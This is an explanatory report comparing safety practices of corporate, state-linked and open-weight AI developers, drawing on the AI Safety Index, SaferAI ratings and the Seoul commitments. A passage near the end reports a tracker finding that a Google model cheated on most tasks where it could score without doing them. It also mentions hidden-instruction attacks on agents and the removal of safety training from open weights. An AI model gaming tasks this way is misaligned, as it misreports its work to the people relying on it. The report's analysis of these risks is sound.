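# Comparing safety practices across corporate, state-linked and open-weight AI developers

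## What are corporate, state-linked and open-weight developers, and what is being compared?

Companies, universities and government institutes all build large AI models, but they differ greatly in how much care they take. Some spend weeks checking whether a new model could help someone make a biological weapon or break into a computer network, while others release a model and publish little about its dangers. Several outside bodies now compare developers' safety practices. The best known comparison is the *AI Safety Index* (2026) from the Future of Life Institute, a US nonprofit, in which a panel of experts grades nine AI companies.

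People comparing AI developers often sort them into "corporate", "state-linked" and "open-weight", but these labels mix two kinds of category. "Corporate" and "state-linked" describe who owns a developer, while "open-weight" describes how it releases a particular model. A government institute can release open weights, and so can a publicly traded company. A comparison therefore has to separate ownership from openness to show whether either is associated with safer conduct.

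### What weights are, and why a developer cannot take them back

A language model is a mathematical function that turns text into numbers, combines them with an enormous set of stored numbers, and produces a probability for each possible next fragment of text. The stored numbers are called weights, or parameters. Training starts from roughly random weights and adjusts them repeatedly to improve the predictions. Nearly everything the trained model can do depends on its weights, while the software that runs it is comparatively short and mostly public.

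Meta released a recent example, Muse Spark Open, on 15 October 2026. According to CNA's *Meta releases open-weight Muse Spark model for coding, agentic tasks*, the model has 816 billion weights, of which 42 billion are active at a time. At one byte per weight, it takes up about 816 gigabytes, which fits on a single consumer hard drive. Mint's *Meta wants to challenge China’s AI dominance* (2026) reports that two Apple desktop computers with up to 512 gigabytes of memory each can hold and run it.

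Someone who downloads the weights can run the model offline, inspect it, and train it further on any material they choose. Users of a closed model send their text to servers run by the developer or a partner. This lets the developer watch for misuse, filter requests and answers, close accounts, fix a fault for everyone at once, or switch the model off. The developer can do none of this to a copy on someone else's machine. Downloaded weights keep the safety training the developer gave them, but further training can weaken or remove it, often for a tiny fraction of the original training cost.

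Releasing a model's weights is irreversible because every download is a complete copy that works without the original. Meta put Muse Spark Open on four download platforms, and seven other companies offered to run it for customers. Meta could ask all eleven to take the model down, but private copies would remain. A licence can forbid certain uses, but to enforce it Meta would have to find the user and go to court. Meta had offered its first LLaMA model only to approved researchers, but in March 2023 someone posted the weights on a public forum, and takedown requests did not recover the copies. Open weights also help safety research because outsiders can examine the model without asking the developer's permission.

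*Release mode* is a property of a model. A developer can release it with open weights, offer it as a closed service, or restrict it to selected users, as Anthropic did with Mythos, a model that can find and exploit previously unknown software flaws. Open weights fall short of full openness, which would also include the training data and training code.

### Who owns whom

*Ownership type* covers both who owns a developer and who controls it, who are often different people. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, is one example. It became a listed company on 19 November 2026, according to WGCU's *Investors scramble for a piece of AI giant Anthropic in blockbuster IPO* (2026). Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026) explains that it is also a public benefit corporation, which must balance shareholders' interests against a stated public purpose. Amazon and Google each hold stakes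 worth more than $100 billion at the offer price, according to The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026), but neither they nor the new public shareholders run the company. The seven co-founders jointly hold one special share with 50.1% of the vote on general matters, and a separate body, the Long-Term Benefit Trust, elects four of the seven directors.

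The trust's power in a dispute is less clear. Its trustees have no financial interest in the company, but NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* notes that they can act only through the directors they elect and cannot dismiss the chief executive themselves. The blogger Zvi, in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, concludes from the share prospectus that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust. So Anthropic is a listed company with a public-benefit mission, and in practice its founders have most of the power.

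The table classifies thirteen developers by ownership and release mode. The ownership and release entries for Google DeepMind, Alibaba, Mistral and the developers in the last four rows reflect what they had made public by the end of 2025. The entries for the other developers are current to November 2026.

| Developer | Headquarters | Ownership type | Release mode |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | San Francisco | Listed public benefit corporation; founders and a trust hold control | Closed; some models for selected users only |
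| OpenAI | San Francisco | Unlisted public benefit corporation under a nonprofit foundation | Closed flagships; some smaller open-weight models |
| Google DeepMind | London | Subsidiary of Alphabet, a listed company | Closed Gemini models; open-weight Gemma models |
| Meta | Menlo Park, California | Listed company; Mark Zuckerberg holds most votes | Both |
| xAI | Palo Alto, California | Part of SpaceX, a listed company; Elon Musk holds most votes | Closed flagships; weights of some older models open |
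| Alibaba | Hangzhou | Listed company | Both, under the Qwen name |
| DeepSeek | Hangzhou | Unlisted; founder holds control; state fund has votes | Open-weight |
| Z.ai | Beijing | Listed company; founders' group holds control; state investors | Mainly open-weight |
| Mistral | Paris | Unlisted private company | Both |
| G42 | Abu Dhabi | Private company with a state fund among its shareholders and the national security adviser as chairman | Open-weight Jais models; other products as services |
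| Technology Innovation Institute (TII) | Abu Dhabi | Government research institute | Open-weight Falcon models |
| Shanghai AI Laboratory | Shanghai | Publicly funded institute | Open-weight Intern models |
| Apertus | Lausanne, Zurich and Lugano | Project of two public universities and the national supercomputing centre | Open-weight, with training data and code |

Several of these entries would have been wrong a year earlier. SpaceX absorbed xAI in February 2026 (BetaNews, *SpaceX Merges With xAI in Historic $1.25 Trillion Deal*, 2026) and went public in June. The analyst Parekh (2026), in *AI*, puts Musk's share of the SpaceX vote at 84%. OpenAI may go public next, although Hürriyet Daily News' *Anthropic began trading after biggest IPO* (2026) reports that OpenAI has no plan to list before 2027.

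Every developer in the table with clear government ties releases at least some open weights. A simple comparison of state-linked developers with companies would therefore also reflect differences in openness, and probably in country and size. The comparison is also limited because the Future of Life Institute grades the first nine developers but none of the last four, which are the closest to a government.

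### Two developers that are hard to place

A state-linked developer is one that a government owns, controls, funds or holds a significant stake in. Being subject to regulation is not enough, because every Chinese developer would then qualify. TII, Shanghai AI Laboratory and Apertus clearly qualify. G42 also qualifies because of its chairman and shareholders, but Z.ai is much harder to classify.

Z.ai, formerly Zhipu, listed in Hong Kong on 8 January 2026 under its formal name, Knowledge Atlas Technology. According to its stock-exchange announcement of 1 June, *Proposed Issue of A Shares and Listing on the Sci-Tech Board* (2026), five individuals, three of them directors, and three partnerships hold a combined 29.84% of the shares and have agreed to vote together. A planned second listing in Shanghai would reduce their stake to between 27.45% and 29.25%. The announcement lists the remaining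 70.16% under "other shareholders", with no separate line for the state.

Z.ai has state investors. The Chinese state broadcaster CGTN (2026) counted Beijing's "core state-owned capital" among the eleven cornerstone investors, who commit to buying shares before an offering opens. The evidence here doesn't show the size of the government's holding, and whether Z.ai should be called state-linked depends on that size. On the available evidence, Z.ai is a listed company controlled by its founders' group, with the state as one shareholder among many.

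DeepSeek presents the same difficulty more acutely. It took no outside money until June 2026, when it raised about $7.4 billion. According to The Decoder's *DeepSeek takes outside money for the first time* (2026), commercial investors such as Tencent received no votes and cannot sell for five years, while China's state-backed AI fund invested directly and kept its voting rights. CIW's *DeepSeek gave Beijing the only outside vote* (2026) puts the fund's contribution at around 1 billion yuan and the founder's control at roughly 84%. At the reported valuation, the fund's money would buy at most about 0.3% of the company. Reuters could not independently verify these details, according to The Paypers' *DeepSeek raises USD 7 bln in debut funding round*. A second round of nearly $16 billion followed in October and, according to The Information's *Behind DeepSeek’s $16 Billion Funding*, brought in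 some of China's most powerful state-backed institutions.

It is unclear whether a tiny stake with a vote counts as "significant", since it may give Beijing more influence than the percentage suggests but is far from ownership. Buying some shares cannot be enough by itself to make a developer state-linked. State funds from Qatar and Abu Dhabi were among xAI's backers, and few people would call xAI state-linked. It makes sense to treat Z.ai and DeepSeek as borderline and to run any comparison both with and without them in the state-linked group, to see whether the result depends on the label.

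Meta is hard to classify for the opposite reason. Its ownership is simple, but it releases some models openly and keeps others closed. Muse Spark began as a closed model in April, and Muse Spark Open is now available for download. So is the smaller Muse Glimmer, which Hugging Face's *Meta is back with Muse Glimmer* (2026) describes as a 30-billion-parameter model under a permissive licence. Meta's stronger Muse Wonder models remain available only through its own services, according to Arab48's *ميتا تتيح "ميوز سبارك" للتنزيل والتشغيل المحلي* (2026). Open-weight status therefore has to be judged for each Meta model rather than for the company as a whole.

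A grade for Meta as a company combines its conduct on open and closed models, so we can learn little about openness from it. Comparing an open Meta model with a closed one of similar ability would be more informative, because the owner, staff and safety policy would be largely the same. Similar comparisons are possible at Alibaba, Google and OpenAI.

### What counts as evidence

The comparisons concern three kinds of conduct, which call for different evidence.

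*Pre-deployment testing* means safety tests that the developer or outsiders complete before release. The most relevant tests are dangerous-capability evaluations, which check whether a model could help cause severe harm, for instance through biological weapons, cyberattacks or loss of human control. Good evidence is a dated report that identifies the version tested, the dangers covered, the results and how hard the testers worked to draw out the model's full ability, since a weak attempt can make a dangerous model look harmless. Outside testing counts for more when the testers are independent of the developer, and the Future of Life Institute now asks companies about their evaluators' financial and governance ties and commercial dependence. Promises to test future models and good scores in mathematics or programming do not count as evidence of safety testing.

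*Safety disclosure* is what a developer publishes about its risks, tests, safeguards and incidents. The main documents are the system card, which reports on a particular model, and the safety framework, which names severe risks, sets thresholds for them and commits the developer to a response when a model reaches one. Disclosure is the easiest of the three to check because the documents are themselves the evidence. Good disclosure includes results, even bad ones, and enough about the method for an outsider to judge them.

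*Release caution* means delaying, restricting, staging or cancelling a release for safety reasons. The reason is hard to establish because developers also hold models back when they are short of computing power, the product is not ready, or a government tells them to. According to the Future of Life Institute, the US Commerce Department ordered the suspension of Anthropic's Fable 5 in June 2026, within days of its release. The order interrupted a release, but it is not evidence of caution by Anthropic. A convincing case would show that a developer had a plan and changed it because of a test result or safety concern, preferably to its own disadvantage.

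All of this evidence can concern a practice, a claim about a practice, or a model's measured behaviour. In the case of Muse Spark Open, the claims are Meta's published statements that it gave the model extra safety training because outsiders can modify open weights, and that the model met release criteria based on the company's own framework. The practice is what Meta's staff actually did, including which tests they ran, on which version, and who could have stopped the release. The behaviour is how the model responds when, for example, a tester asks for help with a nerve agent. Outsiders can measure that themselves, but a refusal would not tell them whether Meta had tested for the danger beforehand. Careful testing also does not guarantee a safe model, because a developer may find a problem and release the model anyway.

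The Future of Life Institute tries to respect the distinction. Its risk assessment category covers tests that companies have carried out rather than commitments they have made, and a separate category uses models' scores on safety benchmarks. But most of its evidence about practices comes from company documents and survey answers, which it admits it cannot verify and must assume to be truthful. It also concedes that poor transparency is difficult to tell apart from poor practice, since a developer that tests thoroughly but publishes nothing can look much like one that does not test.

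### Why ownership might matter

There are reasons to expect ownership to affect conduct, but most of them could make a developer either more or less careful. Investors who want fast growth give managers a motive to shorten tests, though the same investors stand to lose heavily if a model causes a disaster. A valuable reputation gives a company more reason to prevent harm, but also more reason to hide problems. A public mission could make restraint easier. The Straits Times' *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via ‘Founder LLC’* reported that Anthropic warns in its prospectus that its mission may lead to decisions that conflict with its financial interests. Zvi is more critical of the prospectus, and thinks that Anthropic plays down its willingness to make real sacrifices for safety and will not slow down unless the rest of the industry does. A government can order tests and forgo revenue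 more easily than a company can, but it may also want a powerful model quickly for prestige or military use, keep the results secret, and hesitate to enforce rules against a body it owns. Publicly funded researchers have little to sell and usually publish their work, but they may lack the money and specialist staff needed for serious evaluations of dangerous capabilities.

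## How does the AI Safety Index grade companies, and what did it find?

The Future of Life Institute has published four editions of the AI Safety Index since late 2024. The latest, Summer 2026, came out in July, and the institute's home page listed no Winter 2026 edition as of 2 December. No company scored above a C+. Anthropic came first with 2.66 points, on a scale where a C is worth 2 and an A is worth 4, and the French company Mistral came last with 0.33.

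### From documents to grades

The Future of Life Institute chose its nine companies mainly for the strength of their models. It checked the rankings on Arena, a public leaderboard, on 11 April 2026, considered which companies were still investing in the most advanced systems, and included at least one company from each of North America, Europe and Asia. DeepSeek had no model in the top ten then, but the institute kept it for one more edition because of the company's continuing research. Selecting by capability makes it hard for government institutes and universities to qualify.

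The grades rest on 37 indicators, each of which concerns one aspect of a company's conduct. They fall into six domains:

- Risk assessment (6 indicators): tests for dangerous capabilities, how hard the testers tried to draw those capabilities out, and checks by outsiders.
- Current harms (9): scores on safety benchmarks, protection of users' privacy, labelling of AI-generated content, serious incidents and military use.
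- Safety frameworks (4): how well a company's published framework identifies, measures and treats severe risks, and who is responsible for it.
- Existential safety (4): plans and research for keeping control of AI systems that match or exceed human abilities.
- Governance and accountability (4): the company's legal structure and its treatment of whistleblowers.
- Information sharing (10): technical transparency, incident reporting, voluntary commitments and positions on regulation.

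Thirty-five of these indicators also appeared in the previous edition. The two new ones, on incidents and military use, both belong to current harms.

Staff gathered evidence until 3 June 2026. They used system cards, research papers, company policies, benchmark results and press reports, and on 20 April they sent each company a 35-question survey asking for information that companies rarely publish. Nearly half the questions concern whistleblowing, and others cover outside testing and internal use of new models before release. Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, OpenAI and Z.ai answered. Alibaba, DeepSeek, Mistral and xAI did not, although xAI had answered for earlier editions. The staff then sorted the evidence into grading sheets that show the companies side by side on each indicator.

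Seven outside experts graded the companies, including Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley; Yi Zeng, who heads the Beijing Institute of AI Safety and Governance; and Sneha Revanur, founder of the youth advocacy group Encode. Each expert read the evidence for the domains closest to their field and gave every company one letter grade per domain. No formula converted the indicators into a grade, so one expert could give the most weight to outside testing and another to how thoroughly a company tests its own models. The sheets do describe an absolute standard for the grades, so the best company in a weak group doesn't automatically get an A.

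The institute converts the experts' letter grades to numbers, averages them within each domain, and then averages the six domain scores. Each domain therefore counts for a sixth of the final score however many indicators it contains, so the four existential safety indicators together carry as much weight as the ten on information sharing.

### Who scored what

| Company | Score | Overall | Risk assessment | Current harms | Safety frameworks | Existential safety | Governance | Information sharing |
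|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.66 | C+ | C+ | B- | B- | D+ | B | B+ |
| OpenAI | 2.28 | C | C+ | C | C+ | D+ | C | B- |
| Google DeepMind | 2.01 | C | C+ | C | C | D | C- | B- |
| Meta | 1.32 | D+ | D+ | D- | C- | F | D+ | D+ |
| Z.ai | 0.88 | D- | F | C- | D- | F | F | D |
| Alibaba Cloud | 0.87 | D- | F | C- | D- | F | D- | D |
| xAI | 0.65 | F | D- | F | D | F | F | D |
| DeepSeek | 0.47 | F | F | D- | F | F | F | D- |
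| Mistral | 0.33 | F | F | F | F | F | F | D- |

The report's text gives OpenAI a C+ in one place, but the C in its table fits the grading scale better, because a C+ starts at 2.3 points and the published letters are consistent with rounding down. The text also lists the best existential safety grade as a C-, while the highest in the table is a D+.

The largest gap between adjacent companies in the ranking is 0.69 points, between Google DeepMind and Meta. The three companies above the gap are American-owned and have closed flagship models. The six below it include American, Chinese and European companies, and only some of them release their best models with open weights.

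Existential safety lowered every company's score. According to the Future of Life Institute, the panel found no explicit strategy for it even at the top three companies, which scored above the others because they publish relevant research and support outside researchers. All three did best on information sharing. Anthropic is the only company that publishes both its system prompts (the standing instructions a model receives before a conversation starts) and a specification of how its models should behave. In governance, only Anthropic and OpenAI had published a whistleblower policy. The panel lowered Meta's governance score for enforcing a non-disparagement agreement, although it thought the company's written policy was reasonable.

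Only the top four companies and xAI have a safety framework. The panel complained that the frameworks' thresholds are rarely numerical and that four of the five companies had weakened earlier pledges to pause development. In risk assessment, the top three all got a C+, Meta scored slightly lower, and reviewers found little to assess at most of the others.

The ranking differs for current harms, the domain most concerned with outcomes, where Z.ai and Alibaba earned a C-, ahead of Meta and xAI. The panel cited a $375 million jury finding against Meta over children's safety, and reports that xAI's Grok chatbot had generated sexual images of children on a large scale. But Z.ai and Alibaba both failed risk assessment.

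### Safe answers without published tests

The benchmark scores in the index do not depend on what a developer has published. Readers can compare them with the risk assessment grades for eight of the nine companies, but not for Meta, because no scores were available for its Muse Spark model.

| Company | HELM Safety (higher is better) | AIR-Bench (higher is better) | CAIS average (lower is better) | Risk assessment grade |
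|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 0.96 | 0.86 | 34.8 | C+ |
| OpenAI | 0.97 | 0.93 | 42.3 | C+ |
| Google DeepMind | 0.87 | 0.77 | 57.7 | C+ |
| Z.ai | 0.81 | 0.94 | 54.5 | F |
| Alibaba Cloud | 0.98 | 0.86 | 56.3 | F |
| xAI | 0.87 | 0.77 | 47.1 | D- |
| DeepSeek | 0.80 | 0.78 | 60.2 | F |
| Mistral | 0.67 | 0.40 | 69.3 | F |

Stanford's HELM Safety combines five tests of whether a model refuses harmful requests, resists attempts to trick it, avoids social prejudice, and still answers harmless questions that sound dangerous. Alibaba's model scored highest, slightly ahead of OpenAI's and Anthropic's. On AIR-Bench, which measures how often a model refuses requests that break laws or company policies, Z.ai came first.

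Alibaba got an F for risk assessment because the Future of Life Institute found no report from the company of testing for biological, chemical or cyber dangers. The grade shows only that Alibaba either did not run such tests or did not publish them. A company with this grade can still score well on HELM, because it can train a model to refuse harmful requests without measuring how much damage the model could do if someone got past the refusals.

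Alibaba's model did much worse than Anthropic's on six harder tests run by the Center for AI Safety (CAIS), a US nonprofit, which suggests that it is less safe. One test consists of expert-level virology questions that biologists judged a model should refuse. Alibaba's model scored 99.5 and Anthropic's 42.3. The institute describes the figure as a refusal rate, but lower numbers are better on the dashboard, so it must be the percentage of hazardous questions that the model answered. Alibaba's average also leaves out a test in which attackers try to misuse AI agents, because its model has no score for it. Most of its competitors did badly on that test.

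Google DeepMind's model also scored 99.5 on the virus questions and OpenAI's scored 84, although both companies earned a C+ for risk assessment. xAI's model scored 43.9, close to Anthropic's, but the company earned a D- for risk assessment. How well a company documents its testing evidently doesn't determine how readily its model answers dangerous questions.

These comparisons also have some weaknesses. Alibaba's benchmark results are for Qwen3.6-max-preview, while the risk assessment sheet covers Qwen 3.5 Max. Alibaba doesn't release the weights of its strongest Qwen models, so the results can't be used to judge the smaller Qwen models it releases openly. Google's published HELM average of 0.87 can only be reproduced by ignoring its model's score of zero on the prejudice test. That test requires answers to match exactly, so the zero may reflect a formatting problem.

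Newer tests support this. In December 2026 the AI safety startup Gray Swan launched a tracker of how models behave as autonomous agents. According to iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models*, Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash cheated in 62.8% of scenarios where it could score well without doing the task, compared with 0.8% for an OpenAI model and 4.1% for two of Anthropic's. But when attackers hid instructions in material the models had to process, two other Google models did best. Google DeepMind's third place in the index would not have predicted either result, and models from the same company can behave very differently.

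### How the scores have moved

The first edition, which the Future of Life Institute dates to November 2024, covered six companies. The table shows the overall scores since then.

| Company | Summer 2025 | Winter 2025 | Summer 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.64 | 2.67 | 2.66 |
| OpenAI | 2.10 | 2.31 | 2.28 |
| Google DeepMind | 1.76 | 2.08 | 2.01 |
| Meta | 1.06 | 1.10 | 1.32 |
| Z.ai | 0.62 | 1.12 | 0.88 |
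| Alibaba Cloud | not graded | 0.98 | 0.87 |
| xAI | 1.23 | 1.17 | 0.65 |
| DeepSeek | 0.37 | 1.02 | 0.47 |
| Mistral | not graded | not graded | 0.33 |

The top three have kept their order throughout. Between the last two editions, Meta gained 0.22 points and rose from sixth place to fourth, while xAI lost 0.52 points and fell from fourth to seventh. The change in rank makes Meta's improvement look bigger than it was, because only 0.07 points separated fourth from sixth in Winter 2025.

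In the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Winter 2025* (2025), Meta's domain grades rose in risk assessment, safety frameworks, governance and information sharing, and fell only in current harms, from D+ to D-. Since the previous edition, Meta had published a more detailed framework and done more internal and external testing. xAI's grades fell in the same four domains where Meta's rose, including from C to D in information sharing and from D to F in governance. The panel saw no evidence of a meaningful safety team at xAI, but some of the drop may reflect the missing survey, since many of the survey questions are about governance.

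DeepSeek's record is a reason to be careful with the smaller companies' scores. Its score rose from 0.37 to 1.02 and then fell to 0.47 within a year. DeepSeek publishes very little about safety, so it seems more likely that the experts' reading of thin evidence changed than that its practices improved and then deteriorated that much.

Risk assessment grades fell at six of the eight companies that appear in both of the last two editions. Anthropic and OpenAI each fell from B to C+, and all three Chinese companies fell to F. The domain still had six indicators, and the panel was mostly the same, with one new member, Robert Trager of Oxford. Companies may have tested less thoroughly, but the panel may also have expected more as the models became more dangerous. We cannot separate the two explanations using the published grades.

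### How far to trust the grades

The institute cannot always tell a secretive company from a careless one, so a low grade may partly reflect secrecy. Its main remedy is a survey, which helps only the companies that answer. Each of the five companies that answered scored higher than all four that did not. Companies that take safety seriously may be more willing to respond, but responding also brings credit for details they haven't fully published, such as those Google DeepMind and Meta gave about their whistleblower arrangements. Answering doesn't raise a score much by itself, though. Z.ai responded and Alibaba did not, and their scores differ by 0.01.

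Max Tegmark, the institute's chair, told Axios that the survey was already affecting discussions inside the companies and that participation had grown since the early editions (*AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow*, 2026). But participation has not grown since the Winter 2025 edition, which also had five participants and graded eight companies instead of nine, according to the institute's announcement, *AI Company Safety Practices Fall Short of Public Commitments* (Cumming, 2025).

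Another problem is that the grades depend on the panel's discretion, and the institute keeps individual grades confidential, so outsiders can't see how much the experts disagreed. If all seven experts graded every domain and one of them raised a company by a full letter in one domain, the domain average would rise by one seventh of a point and the overall score by a sixth of that, or about 0.024. This would be enough to put Alibaba ahead of Z.ai, or to lift OpenAI back to a C+. In practice not every expert grades every domain, so a single opinion can count for more. Closing the gap between Google DeepMind and Meta would take about 29 such changes. Small differences in the ranking therefore mean little, but one expert's judgment is much less likely to change which companies are in the top three.

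The Future of Life Institute concedes that letting experts use their judgement can conflict with treating every company consistently. It therefore gives all the experts the same evidence and an absolute scale. This limits random differences between their grades, but averaging the grades cannot correct for an outlook that most of the panel shares.

This matters because the publisher is an advocacy group. As Axios noted, the institute has long campaigned for strong action against catastrophic AI risk, and several panellists, including Russell and David Krueger of the University of Montreal, share this concern. The institute openly aims to put reputational pressure on companies. The indicators also reflect its priorities. One is whether a company has endorsed an October 2025 statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists agree that it is safe. A company could reasonably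 reject that proposal and still test its models carefully.

The institute replies that it selected the panellists for their expertise and lack of conflicts of interest, and that they alone decide the grades. It acknowledges that the leading governance frameworks do not explicitly address existential risk strategy, but argues that many prominent researchers consider such planning urgent. If we drop the existential safety domain and average the other five letter grades, the top four companies stay in the same order and xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral remain at the bottom. The top companies would score higher, though, so a critic could fairly say that the institute's harsh verdict on the whole industry depends partly on its own view of the risks.

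Another complaint is that the index rewards companies for behaving like American ones, which write and publish their own safety policies. According to the Future of Life Institute, China's national rules require companies to file their algorithms with regulators and carry out security assessments before deployment, and official technical standards are widely followed even where they are voluntary. The institute suggests that this may partly explain why Chinese companies make fewer voluntary commitments, so it gives the panel a summary of the relevant Chinese rules in each domain. The rules sometimes help the Chinese companies. For example, all three get credit for labelling AI-generated text, because a national standard requires it.

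The summary gives less reason to excuse the Chinese companies' Fs in risk assessment. The institute found no binding national rule or standard in China that explicitly addresses the most severe risks of advanced AI. A draft standard from Shanghai lists dangers such as biological weapons and self-replication, but its detailed testing requirements focus on cyberattacks. A national policy document, the AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0, recommends regular testing but has no legal force. A Chinese company could therefore follow every binding rule without testing for the most dangerous capabilities. It could also have run tests and shared the results only with officials, in which case the index would miss them. Location can't explain all the low grades, since xAI is American and Mistral, which ranked last, is European.

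Mistral raised a different objection, telling Axios that the method penalises open-weight developers, whose customers decide how to adapt a model and can add the safeguards they need. Mistral also thinks it is dangerous for a handful of companies to decide in private what is safe for everyone. NDTV's *Global AI Firms Lag On Safety Measures, Report Warns* carried a similar complaint from the company, along with Tegmark's reply that the institute had contacted Mistral many times about the survey without success.

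This objection has some merit. One indicator treats the release of full weights as a weakness unless the developer has made the safeguards hard to remove. But another gives credit for weights that people can run privately, and these are only two of the nine indicators in one domain. Most of Mistral's poor result has other causes. An open-weight developer can have a safety framework, answer the survey and publish tests for dangerous capabilities, but Mistral did none of these. Its model also came last of the eight tested on all four benchmark suites in the index, including TrustLLM. Customers may add protections that these benchmarks do not capture, but someone who downloads the model and adds nothing gets the behaviour that the benchmarks measured.

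### A narrower comparison: SaferAI

SaferAI, a nonprofit that specialises in AI risk management, also rates AI companies, but it scores only their published safety frameworks. It last updated its ratings in July 2026. It assesses four parts of each framework: how the company identifies risks, how it analyses them and sets thresholds, what it does to reduce them, and who is in charge.

SaferAI's narrower scope makes its ratings easier to check, because anyone can read the same document. However, the ratings assess a company's plan, and don't cover whether it ran the tests it promised or how its model answers a question about viruses. The index covers these matters as well, but relies more on company statements and the judgement of its panel.

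The two comparisons are not independent. The Future of Life Institute took the indicators for its safety frameworks domain from SaferAI and used evidence SaferAI supplied, although its own panel decided the grades. If both organisations rate a company's framework highly, the second rating adds less support than it would if they had worked separately.

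## Who signed the Seoul commitments, and who kept them?

Twenty AI developers have promised to publish a safety framework of the kind that SaferAI rates, and twelve have done so, according to the latest evidence. The promise is part of the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, which the British and South Korean governments announced with sixteen signatories at the AI Seoul Summit on 21 May 2024. MLex (2025) reported that four more companies (Nvidia, Magic, MiniMax and 01.AI) joined in February 2025, days before the follow-up summit in Paris. The UK government's official page, *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), shows no update after that.

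The commitments allow a fairer comparison than the AI Safety Index in one respect. Every signatory made the same promise with the same deadline, and the signatories include large listed companies, start-ups and two state-linked developers from Abu Dhabi.

### What the signatories promised

The full text is available in AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), a copy in an online archive of AI policy documents. Signatories undertook to publish a safety framework focused on severe risks by the Paris summit. They also promised to:

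- assess the risks of their most advanced models before deployment and, where appropriate, before and during training;
- set thresholds at which a severe risk would be intolerable unless they reduced it, and check how close each model is to them;
- explain which safeguards will keep the risk below the thresholds, and what they will do if a model reaches one;
- give named people the responsibility and resources to carry this out;
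- tell the public how they are implementing all of it, and share more sensitive details privately with trusted bodies such as their own government.

Under the strictest clause, signatories commit "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all" if they cannot bring its risks below the thresholds.

Each company chooses its own thresholds and needs to consult its government only "as appropriate". Signatories may also change their approach if they publish the change and their reasons. The commitments apply only to models that match or exceed the most advanced ones, so a smaller developer could argue that none of its models qualify, although the duty to publish a framework had no such exception. The commitments do not forbid releasing weights, and mention them only to require good security for weights that a developer has not released.

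### Who published a framework

METR, a US nonprofit that evaluates AI models, keeps a list of the published frameworks. Its *Frontier AI Safety Policies* listed twelve in December 2025. Six signatories had not published one: 01.AI, Inflection AI, MiniMax, Mistral, the Technology Innovation Institute (TII) and Zhipu, now called Z.ai. IBM had only summarised its existing practices, and Samsung's framework covered AI that runs on its devices.

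The same twelve companies already appeared in the March 2025 edition of METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), about a month after the deadline. No other signatory joined them in the following nine months. The Future of Life Institute found that Mistral and Z.ai still had no framework in June 2026. It doesn't grade the other six signatories, so twelve out of twenty remains the best count of those with a framework.

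The table gives each signatory's ownership in February 2025, when the promise fell due. Anthropic, Z.ai and xAI's parent company have since gone public. The third column shows whether the developer released the weights of a language model it had trained itself between the start of 2023 and that date. "By" before a month means that METR had listed the framework by then.

| Signatory | Ownership in February 2025 | Open weights by then | Framework first published | Latest known revision |
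|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | Listed company | No | By March 2025 | None known |
| Anthropic | Unlisted public benefit corporation | No | September 2023 | April 2026 |
| Cohere | Unlisted company | Yes | By March 2025 | None known |
| G42 | State-linked company | Yes | By March 2025 | None known |
| Google | Listed company | Yes | May 2024 | April 2026 |
| IBM | Listed company | Yes | No (summary of practices) | – |
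| Inflection AI | Unlisted public benefit corporation | No | No | – |
| Meta | Listed company | Yes | By March 2025 | April 2026 |
| Microsoft | Listed company | Yes | By March 2025 | None known |
| Mistral | Unlisted company | Yes | No | – |
| Naver | Listed company | No | By March 2025 | None known |
| OpenAI | Unlisted, under a nonprofit | No | By August 2024 | April 2025 |
| Samsung Electronics | Listed company | No | No (on-device AI only) | – |
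| TII | Government institute | Yes | No | – |
| xAI | Unlisted company | Yes | By March 2025, as a draft | August 2025 |
| Z.ai | Unlisted company with state investors | Yes | No | – |
| Nvidia (joined 2025) | Listed company | Yes | By March 2025 | None known |
| Magic (joined 2025) | Unlisted company | No | By March 2025 | None known |
| MiniMax (joined 2025) | Unlisted company | Yes | No | – |
| 01.AI (joined 2025) | Unlisted company | Yes | No | – |

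At least two of the frameworks are older than the commitments. The changelog in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) dates the first version to September 2023, and AGORA's *Google DeepMind Frontier Safety Framework Version 1.0* (2024) dates that framework to four days before the Seoul summit. The commitments may have pushed other companies to publish frameworks, but they can't be why Anthropic and Google DeepMind first did.

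The results by group are as follows.

| Group | Published a framework |
|---|---|
| Listed companies | 6 of 8 |
| Companies with a public-benefit mission or nonprofit control | 2 of 3 |
| Other unlisted companies | 3 of 7 |
| State-linked developers | 1 of 2 |
| Had released open weights | 7 of 13 |
| Had not released open weights | 5 of 7 |
| Headquarters in the United States | 9 of 11 |
| Headquarters in China | 0 of 3 |
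| Headquarters elsewhere | 3 of 6 |

Listed companies did better than unlisted ones without a special mission, perhaps only because they are larger. A company like Microsoft has lawyers and policy staff who can write such a document, while a start-up may not. All eight listed companies kept this part of the promise if we count the partial efforts of IBM and Samsung.

Of the two state-linked developers, G42 published a framework and TII did not, although both are in Abu Dhabi and both have released open weights. Two developers are far too few to support a conclusion. If Z.ai were also counted as state-linked, one of the three would have published a framework.

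Signatories that had released open weights were somewhat less likely to publish a framework than those that had not (54% compared with 71%). The difference comes from the three Chinese signatories, all of which had released open weights and none of which had published a framework. Without them, the figures are almost identical, at 7 of 10 and 5 of 7. Whether a signatory published a framework is more closely related to its country than to its ownership or openness, but this evidence is also weak because only three signatories are Chinese.

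DeepSeek and Alibaba never signed the Seoul commitments, so they broke no promise by not publishing a safety framework. Both companies and Z.ai have signed a set of Chinese industry commitments.

### What the frameworks contain

A company can publish a safety framework that omits what it promised in Seoul. In the December 2025 edition of its comparison, METR checked the twelve frameworks for nine common elements, three of which correspond closely to the Seoul text. It found that nine of the twelve included capability thresholds, nine included conditions for halting deployment, and eight included conditions for halting development.

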